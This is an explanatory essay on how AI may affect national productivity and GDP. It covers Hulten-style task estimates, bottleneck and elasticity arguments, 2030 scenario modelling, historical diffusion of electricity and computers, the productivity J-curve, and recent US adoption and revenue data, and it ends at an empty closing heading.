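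Rapid progress in AI can give firms a reason to delay reorganising around it. Suppose a redesign costs $1 million and saves $800,000 a year, so it pays for itself in 15 months. If the firm expects better agents to make the redesign obsolete after a year, it should expect to lose $200,000. The length of task that agents can finish is doubling every few months, so many managers could reasonably postpone an expensive reorganisation even if they expect AI to transform their business.

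New firms have no old jobs to redesign. Imas and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Koning in which start-ups built around AI employed 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time and had flatter hierarchies. Farach cites Ewens and Giroud's finding that American public companies also removed layers of management after adopting AI. If start-ups drive most of the change, its pace will depend more on how quickly they can win customers, raise money and obtain licences than on how quickly old firms can retrain their staff. That may be quick in software, but a new hospital would take longer because it needs a building.

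## From task gains to national output

Halving the cost of bookkeeping adds little to national output, because a country spends only a small part of its income on bookkeeping. To estimate what AI adds to the whole economy, economists therefore weight the saving on each task by that task's share of all costs.

### One formula, two totals

The rule behind this weighting is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

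rise in TFP ≈ share of all costs that AI affects × average saving on those costs

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of a country's costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The country can do the same bookkeeping with 0.2% less of its labour and capital and use what it saves to produce other things, so TFP rises by about 0.2%. This figure hardly depends on how bookkeeping combines with other tasks or what people buy with the savings. In an efficient economy, firms already spend each dollar where it is worth most, so the small adjustments that follow a small saving add almost nothing to the gain.

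Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate the gain from AI over ten years:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Using it would be profitable on 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On these tasks, it would save 27% of labour costs.
4. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving on them is about 14%.
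5. The gain is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66%.

Acemoglu gives the same figures in Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024). An earlier draft of the paper put the gain at 0.71%, or below 0.55% after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn because success depends on context and is difficult to measure. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on that draft, stresses that the 0.71% covers the whole decade and calls 0.71 percentage points a year plausible.

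Two months later, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, reached almost exactly that higher figure with Acemoglu's own formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two groups of inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
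| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but every difference pushes in the same direction.

The largest disagreement is about what share of tasks AI could affect. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a task-by-task assessment of whether a language model could save a lot of time. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. Aghion and Bunel consider anything from 18.5% to 68% reasonable given the research.

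Both figures for profitability are based on a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. The study found that, at current costs, American firms would save money by automating 23% of the tasks suited to computer vision. Acemoglu holds that share constant for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which would raise the share to about 50%. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

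Acemoglu's 23% now looks too low. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given AI capability falls 13-fold a year, much faster than either of these assumptions. Cheaper computing does little for tasks where human checking is the main expense, but it should still make more than 23% of tasks profitable to automate within a decade.

Acemoglu estimates the saving on labour costs by averaging a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel add a 56% gain for programmers, which Acemoglu excluded because the experiment tested a very narrow task. They also use 25% instead of 14% for the customer service staff, whose gains grew during the first months.

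Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 percentage points a year, using the lowest value they consider reasonable for every input, to 1.24, using the highest. Even this range leaves out AI's effect on research. That omission is also the main complaint in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong.

Merali's estimate of 20% over ten years used the same method but did not account for the share of tasks that would be profitable to automate. Multiplying the estimate by Acemoglu's figure for that share, 23%, lowers it to 4.6%. Using Aghion and Bunel's figure of 50% instead gives 10%.

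### What happens when tasks become free

Hulten's theorem uses a task's current share of spending, but a large fall in cost can change that share. Software, for example, makes up about 2% of the American economy. If its price fell by 99% and people kept spending 2% of their income on it, GDP would rise by nearly 10%. But a firm that can already run its payroll has little use for a hundred times as much payroll software. If people spend a smaller share of their income on software as it gets cheaper, each further price cut adds less to GDP.

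The elasticity of substitution measures how strong this effect is. Economists often assume a value of 0.5 for the elasticity between tasks, which makes the arithmetic simple:

1/Y = s₁/y₁ + s₂/y₂ + …

Here Y is total output, each s is a task's original share of costs, and each y is the amount of that task the economy performs. Y and every y start at 1. If half of all tasks become free, the economy can perform unlimited amounts of them, so their terms fall to zero. That leaves 1/Y = 0.5, so output doubles if the people who did those tasks do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining tasks, twice as many people work on each one, so 1/Y = 0.5/2 and output quadruples instead.

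If 90% of tasks become free, output is 10 times as large when workers stay put and 100 times as large when they all move. For any elasticity σ below one, and a share s of tasks that become free, the two multiples are:

workers stay put: (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

workers move: (1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

The second formula assumes that labour is the only input and workers start out evenly spread across tasks. The table shows output as a multiple of its original level for two elasticities.

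| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The last tasks to be automated raise output the most. At an elasticity of 0.5, with workers staying put, making the first 50% of tasks free doubles output. Going from 90% to 95% doubles it again, although that adds only a tenth as many tasks. By then, the remaining tasks take up nearly all spending, so automating half of them removes half of what limits output. If one forecaster expects AI to leave people 10% of tasks and another expects 1%, their forecasts of output differ by a factor of 10 to 100, even though their views of AI may seem similar.

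Whether workers stay in their occupations or move to others depends partly on how much time has passed. A translator who loses work to AI may need years to qualify as a nurse, and some never will. Output would therefore start near the lower figure and rise towards the higher one as people retrained and young people chose different careers.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls bottleneck tasks weak links. The idea goes back to Baumol's cost disease. When factories become more productive and string quartets do not, concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods and take up a larger share of spending. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on essential work that is hard to improve.

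Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. They estimate that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, makes up a third of GDP. If that work were free, GDP would rise by just under a fifth at the same elasticity. It would rise by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75.

These gains are small partly because the displaced workers don't move into other work. Suppose cognitive work, other human work and machine work each account for a third of GDP, and the elasticity is 0.5. If all the displaced workers moved into the other human work, doubling its labour, GDP would double instead of rising by 50%. If the country also doubled its stock of machines, GDP would triple.

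There is reasonable evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines typically find values around 0.5. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because those studies also count firms that hand a task from a worker to a machine. Spending on computers also fits an elasticity below one. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of national income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. However, some studies that compare occupations find elasticities above one, and none of this evidence comes from an economy in which most tasks had become nearly free.

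Jones and Tonetti also use American data to test how much weak links have mattered. They estimate that since 1950, machines' productivity at each task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had kept improving their machines but never used them for any task that people still did in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. Most growth came from extending machines to more tasks, because weak links elsewhere soon limited the gains from better machines on the old tasks.

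The weakest part of this evidence is the history of which tasks firms automated. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines performed in each decade. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then simulate the future with a model in which automation also speeds up research. If the whole economy keeps automating at its past pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If it automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates without limit and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Both results depend on how many tasks people keep doing. If people always do 5% of tasks, such as looking after a confused patient at night, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at that 5%.

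*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth can accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that the elasticity stops mattering once AI can do the weak links too, and attributes the disagreement to different expectations about how general AI will be. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

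The formulas are compatible with both positions. If AI does 100% of tasks, output has no limit whatever the elasticity, but as long as people still do some essential tasks, a low elasticity makes the gains far smaller. Human-level AI that can do only cognitive work would leave most of the economy's other tasks to people, so under these assumptions it would not be enough for a growth explosion, though it could still raise output substantially. A 50% gain spread over ten years would add about four percentage points to annual growth.

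### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of multiplication to model the American economy up to 2030. Its five researchers include Charles Jones, who wrote the weak-link paper with Tonetti. The Anthropic Institute published the working paper in September. The institute's parent company sells AI, so it has an interest in what people believe AI is worth. The paper presents its views as the researchers' own and attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios.

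The effect on TFP is roughly

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of human work that AI affects, and d is diffusion, the share of that work people actually do with AI. The last term, a, is the productivity gain on each task, measured as a logarithm. A value of 0.30 means a gain of 35%, 0.45 means 57%, and 0.80 means 123%. In the substantial scenario, the gain is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or 3.2%. The full model, which also allows for bottlenecks and for some extra research, gives 3.1%.

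| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI affects (m) | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion (d) | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.3 to 0.4% | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | not reported | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
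| GDP growth in the past year | not reported | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The mid-2026 figure for TFP comes from applying the short formula to the starting values. As in Acemoglu's dispute with Aghion and Bunel, moderate differences in the inputs multiply into a large difference in the result. Each of the three inputs is at most three times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but their product is 20 times as high.

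The modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year gain in about six years. MIT Stone Center converts the scenarios to annual TFP growth of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points, which puts Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 slightly above the substantial scenario's 0.51. The gains arrive late, which the averages don't show. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15.4% in a year even though AI does less than half of cognitive work and no physical work. If the threshold for transformation is 10% annual growth, the transformation would begin before AI reached human level. But much of this growth comes from AI spreading to more tasks, so growth would slow once AI had spread across all cognitive work, unless something else kept it high.

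### Why GDP rises more than TFP

GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP in all three scenarios because AI also leads firms to invest more. AI makes capital more productive, so more investment becomes worthwhile, and firms that automate tasks need computers and data centres in place of employees. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. This extra capital adds about five percentage points to GDP and TFP adds three, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point.

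How much capital firms get depends on how readily savers and investors supply it. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the price of renting capital increases the supply by 3%. They acknowledge that this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but they choose a fairly high value because investors around the world finance computing equipment and developers can build it within a year or two. If supply increases by only 1%, GDP rises by 21% in the extreme scenario and 6.4% in the substantial one. If capital is available without limit at today's price, GDP rises by 43% in the extreme scenario and 10% in the substantial one.

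The extreme scenario requires a very large amount of investment. Its capital stock is 56% above the path without AI, and capital in the model is normally worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP. Firms have to install almost all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That would take extra investment of about 56% of GDP a year, compared with total investment of about 24% in an economy without AI. The substantial scenario needs an extra 14% of GDP a year or so, which is still a lot. Even if AI improves as fast as the extreme scenario assumes, 32% by 2030 is probably too high.

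### Measured inputs and assumed ones

The starting values for m and d are loosely based on data. Korinek and colleagues take the 14% from records of which work tasks people do with Anthropic's Claude. This is probably conservative, since the data are from late 2025 and some kinds of use are counted at half weight. For diffusion, they start from a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI, then lower the figure to 10% because those firms use AI for only some of their work. The starting gains of 0.30 to 0.45 are assumptions that draw on field trials.

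All the values for 2030 are assumptions. To reach them in the three and a half years from mid-2026, the share of work that people do with AI has to rise about threefold in the modest scenario, ninefold in the substantial one and 21-fold in the extreme one.

The modest scenario also assumes that the gain per task stops growing, which would be a sharp break with recent progress. The gain rises by 0.028 a year in the substantial scenario and by 0.10 in the extreme one. Merali found that task times fell by 0.083 a year on the same logarithmic scale, which is much closer to the extreme scenario, but that trend comes from short tasks in a chat window.

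Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median respondent's answers implied a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. The survey is a useful record of public expectations, but most respondents have no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve or spread.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers only cognitive work and leaves out robots that take over physical tasks, which is the main reason its scenarios stop at 2030. If robots improved quickly, the gains would be larger and fewer bottlenecks would remain.

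The model also assumes that someone always buys what the economy can produce, which rules out slumps in demand. In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed and total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. In a real economy, workers who lost their jobs or feared losing them might cut their spending, and firms would then sell less and lay off more people. GDP could therefore fall well short of the model's figures even if AI worked as well as expected.

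Faster research has little effect in the scenarios. A richer economy spends more on research, but by 2030 this raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6%, even in the extreme scenario. In the model, better research does not improve AI itself or automate more tasks, so Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. Any speed-up from AI helping to build better AI has to be included in the gain per task that they assume.

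The gain also depends heavily on diffusion, which rises from 10% to 60% in the extreme scenario. If AI were equally capable but diffusion reached only 20%, the short formula would give a TFP gain of 4.8% instead of 14.4%. Korinek and colleagues note that people have adopted language models unusually fast, but most earlier technologies spread much more slowly.

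## Why past technologies took decades to pay

Economists who expect AI's economic benefits to come slowly usually point to electricity and computers, because both spread for decades before national productivity growth picked up. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of American factories' mechanical power around 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and just over half in 1919. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI makes a similar advance in three and a half years, spreading from 10% to 60% of the work it could help with.

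### Electric motors in factories

American factories could buy electric motors from the 1880s. But according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand where belts from the shaft could reach them, the walls had to be strong enough to support the shaft, and a change in one department could stop the whole plant. The first factories to use electricity mostly kept this arrangement, but replaced the steam engine with a motor or used several motors that each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines.

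The large gains came when firms gave every machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them, in a light single-storey building, and shut down one department while the others kept working. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electricity saved energy but mattered more because it let industry get more output from the same capital and labour.

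Factory owners had good reason to delay switching from steam to electricity. Suppose a steam plant costs $90 to run for each unit it produces, while a new electric plant costs $95 a unit ($75 to run plus $20 for the building and machines). Someone without a plant would choose electricity, because a new steam plant would cost $110 a unit with the same $20 included. Someone who already owns a steam plant would save money by keeping it, because $90 is less than $95. If cheaper power then cuts the electric plant's running cost to $65, its full cost falls to $85, and the owner would save money by replacing a steam plant that still works.

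David and Wright describe a similar sequence. They attribute most of the slow adoption before the 1920s to old plants that were still too useful to replace. The real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially after 1914–17, and firms built fully electric plants in the 1920s, when investment conditions were good.

Labour had also become expensive. The First World War and the immigration restrictions that followed ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright credit the productivity surge to electricity and the new labour market together. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause, and output per unit of capital rose most where firms had electrified most. But this evidence can't show how large the surge would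 have been if labour had stayed cheap. The 40-year delay is therefore a poor guide to how long another technology would take under different conditions.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

American productivity growth slowed further after Solow made his remark about computers in 1987. According to David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988, and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996. TFP grew by 0.11% a year in the last of these periods.

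Economists offered three explanations: that the statistics missed the gains, that enthusiasts had oversold computers, or that the gains would come only after a long and costly transition. David had argued for the third explanation since 1989, when *Computer and Dynamo* compared computers with the generators that had made electric power practical. Such technologies need new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and regulations, which David expected to take decades to put in place.

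Part of the paradox arose because computers were still a small part of the economy. Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by 17% a year and software by 15%. But hardware earned only about 0.9% of national income and software 0.7%, so together they added about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth (0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15). David accepted that Sichel's point might be valid but objected that it did not explain why TFP growth had collapsed. The historian Nicholas Crafts, cited by the IMF (2025), similarly found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first such a small part of the economy.

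Growth then recovered. Output per hour rose by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, and most economists now attribute the surge to the maturing of information technology (Sytsma, 2025, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*). This fits David's account, although his forecast of a recovery gave no date, which made it hard to get wrong.

The surge lasted only about ten years, and productivity growth then fell to about half that rate. The gains from electricity lasted longer. David and Wright think the 1920s in many respects launched an era of high growth that continued into the 1970s. Faster growth that follows a long wait may therefore last a decade or half a century.

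### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians count investment. Sytsma explains that in the national accounts they record $100 million spent on a factory as investment, but if a company spends the same amount on developing an AI model, redesigning its work and retraining its staff, they record much of it as an operating cost.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modelled how this distorts the productivity figures. While firms are redesigning and retraining, they use labour and capital to build something the statistics don't count as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later the redesigned work raises output, but the statistics show no extra input to explain it, so measured productivity growth is too high. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

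Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods to reorganise the firm around AI. The new system starts in year 4, when all 100 employees together produce $12 million worth of goods.

| Year | Employees making goods | Goods produced | Unrecorded investment | Measured productivity | Productivity with the investment counted |
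|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10 million | none | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | $9 million | $1 million | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | $9 million | $1 million | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | $12 million | none | 120 | 115 |

The last column treats the two years of reorganisation as an asset worth $2 million. If interest and wear cost 20% of its value a year, the firm uses $400,000 worth of that asset in year 4, on top of $10 million of labour. Output per unit of input is then 12 / 10.4, or 15% above year 1. The official figures would show productivity falling 10% and then jumping by a third, when it actually stayed level for two years and then rose 15%.

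Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American TFP would be 11.3% higher at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 if the hidden investment that went with computers and software were counted. The gap was still widening by about 0.3 percentage points a year, so the official figures continued to understate growth long after the 1990s surge. The 2018 paper found small but growing effects for AI. McElheran (2025) found J-curve effects from AI in manufacturing, and concludes that early results may disappoint most where older, established firms dominate. An updated version, McElheran (2026), also reports these effects.

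The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth, because unrecorded investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising. If the firm in the example kept ten people on reorganisation for good, its measured productivity would drop only once. To hide one percentage point of national productivity growth a year for five years, unrecorded investment would have to rise by 1% of GDP every year. By the fifth year it would equal 5% of GDP, more than a fifth of what the American economy normally invests. That is possible, so the J-curve could explain why the early effects of AI look small. It could not hide an economic transformation, because growth of 10% a year would be too large to hide for long.

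Flat productivity statistics are also weak evidence that a J-curve is under way. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* points out that they are equally consistent with AI adding little even after firms adopt it. To distinguish between these explanations, economists would have to find the hidden investment, for example by measuring how much time staff spend on redesign and training.

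### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the title does not mean that they expect small effects. They expect transformative ones that take decades to arrive, because AI has to pass through four stages and each has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with programming:

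1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. In early adoption, people learn what they can do with the products, such as making simple apps.
4. In adaptation, organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. In the programming example, software might become extremely personalised.

Better models do little to speed up the last stage. American air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

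Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where errors are dangerous. Prospect summarises two of their examples. AI tools that predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have often failed when hospitals used them. Self-driving cars took far longer than their developers expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

Slow adoption could also slow the technology itself, if developers learn what goes wrong mainly from real use. *Lab vs. Life*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, interprets the essay as implying that each advance in AI must wait until firms have widely deployed the previous one. It counters that an AI that became extremely good at tasks such as coding might develop general skills that let it improve quickly in other areas with little feedback. So far the evidence partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since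 METR's time horizons have grown much more slowly in self-driving than in software.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that AI companies can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost instantly, and that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But they maintain that access is different from use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In a footnote, they add that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI automates the research that improves AI, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

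Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He still doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

By November 2026 the emphasis had moved from identifying obstacles to removing them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace. They announce a research organisation to study both recursive self-improvement and the bottlenecks that hold back AI's benefits. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they want to know whether testing could become faster too.

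They also mention resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". So adoption in dangerous fields may stay slow even after the technical problem that first justified caution is solved. But rules and public attitudes can change faster than factories wear out, so a delay of decades is less certain if rules and attitudes are the main obstacle.

### Why AI could spread faster

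The wait for national productivity gains seems to have become shorter with each major technology:

| Technology | Starting point | When productivity gains appeared | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | James Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | 60 years |
| Electricity in American factories | Electric motors, 1880s | 1920s | 40 years |
| Computers in the United States | First commercial microprocessor, 1971 | Mid-1990s | 25 years |

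Each wait is roughly two thirds as long as the one before. If that continued, a technology that started with ChatGPT in late 2022 would pay off in the late 2030s. But the pattern depends on which starting dates we choose. If we count from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s, the wait for computers was over 40 years, about as long as electricity's.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. These lags measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, and it may take much longer to raise productivity there. Comin and Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones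 in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

AI also has the advantage of reaching users over networks and devices they already have, whereas electricity had to wait for power stations and transmission lines. This advantage has mattered, since Americans took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet at comparable stages, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. The first users of a free product are often just curious, though. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

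People can also use AI in ordinary language, without learning to program. Merali's translators worked faster with AI on tasks that took only minutes, so people can get at least some of the benefit with little training. The disappointing grades in Merali's second experiment suggest that using AI well is harder.

Unlike an electric motor, AI may help with its own installation. An agent could write the software that connects it to a firm's old systems, convert records and prepare staff training. This is plausible because agents are so good at programming. But the experiments by Merali and METR timed individual tasks, so they can't show whether whole firms reorganise faster with an agent's help. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit AI into their operations.

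The argument with the largest economic consequences is that AI can replace a worker as well as serve as a tool. A new tool often pays off only after a firm has redesigned jobs around it. A replacement can take over a job as it stands, with the same manager, deadlines and software. Early factories made a similar swap when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts in place. They gained little because power was a small part of their costs, but wages are a much larger part. If power makes up 3% of a firm's costs and a new motor halves that, the firm cuts its total costs by 1.5%. If work done on computers makes up 30% and AI halves that, the firm cuts its total costs by 15% before redesigning anything.

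Replacing workers also differs from replacing steam plants. An owner who had already paid for a steam plant could not get that money back by scrapping it, but a firm pays its employees every month. An AI that did the same job for less would save money as soon as the firm stopped paying the salary. Notice periods, employment law and public opposition could delay that saving, but the firm would not have to wait for its old equipment to wear out.

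So far, the evidence that agents can substitute for people is strongest for work that firms already buy from outsiders, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those clients would not have had to reorganise to use an agent's work. Permanent jobs are harder to hand over because agents still do not learn a firm's habits as a new employee would. AI that matched people at this too would fit into existing jobs much more easily than electricity or computers did. The history of those technologies is therefore a weaker guide to the effects of human-level AI than to the spread of today's agents.

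## What the economic data show so far

Estimates of how far AI has spread through the American economy vary widely between surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. Adoption was about 18% among firms, 41% among workers and 78% in a survey of senior executives. The surveys cover different groups and measure different things, and much of what they count as adoption is light use that could hardly affect output.

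### How many firms and workers use AI

The Census Bureau runs the largest survey of firms. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau sends questions every two weeks to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each firm answers once every twelve weeks. One question is whether the firm used AI in the past two weeks.

Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". By that definition, adoption rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then began asking about any business function, which includes drafting emails, and the figure jumped to about 18%. If a chart joins the two series, most of the jump comes from the new wording. Under the new wording, adoption rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October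 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The bureau has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, so later figures may again not be comparable with earlier ones.

These percentages count a corner shop and a national bank equally. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with five employees each and one with 505. If only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 1% of firms, but just over half of all employees work for a firm that uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that weighting firms by employment raised the measured adoption rate from 18% to 32% around the end of 2025. By October 2026, the rate among firms with at least 250 employees was about 41%. Adoption also varies by industry, with about 40% of firms in the information sector using AI in May,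 compared with 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a higher figure from payment records, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September. The data appear to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card issuer, and those customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm.

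Surveys of workers make it easier to distinguish frequent AI use from any use. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs, 30% used it at least a few times a week and 15% used it daily, according to Gallup data in Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming come closer to measuring economic value by asking people who used generative AI at work in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. In the first quarter of 2026, the reported time savings equaled 2.2% of all hours worked in the United States, up from 1.6% a year earlier, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

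Even 2.2% may overstate the effect on output. Workers can misjudge how much time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did. They may also spend the saved time on things other than work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* warns that some estimates assume people put all the time they save to productive use.

### What the sellers earn

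The companies that develop AI models have grown extremely fast and now make up a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output (roughly its total sales), according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026).

The typical firm still spends little on AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 financial executives. The median firm expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or about $300 per employee at a firm of median size. The average was $8.3 million, so a small number of very large buyers account for most of the spending.

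Revenue shows that customers think AI is worth paying for, especially if they renew their subscriptions. It is a poor measure of what AI adds to national output. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million a year for AI, which costs the seller $1 million in chips, electricity and staff to provide. The effect on national output could be any of these:

- The AI replaces other software that cost just as much to provide. Output doesn't change.
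- The AI does work that used to take up $5 million worth of staff time, and the staff move to equally productive work elsewhere. Output rises by about $4 million.
- The firm tries the AI and gets nothing useful from it. The country has used up $1 million worth of resources that could have produced something else.

The seller's revenue is the same in all three cases. In the second, the customer keeps most of the gain.

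Adding up AI companies' revenue can also count the same money twice. If a company buys access to a model for $60 and sells a coding tool built on it for $100, the two companies' combined revenue is $160, although the final customer paid only $100. Falling prices, on the other hand, make revenue understate growth in the amount of AI supplied. If the price of a given capability falls 13-fold in a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated, a seller whose revenue stays flat may be supplying 13 times as much of it.

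### The productivity pickup

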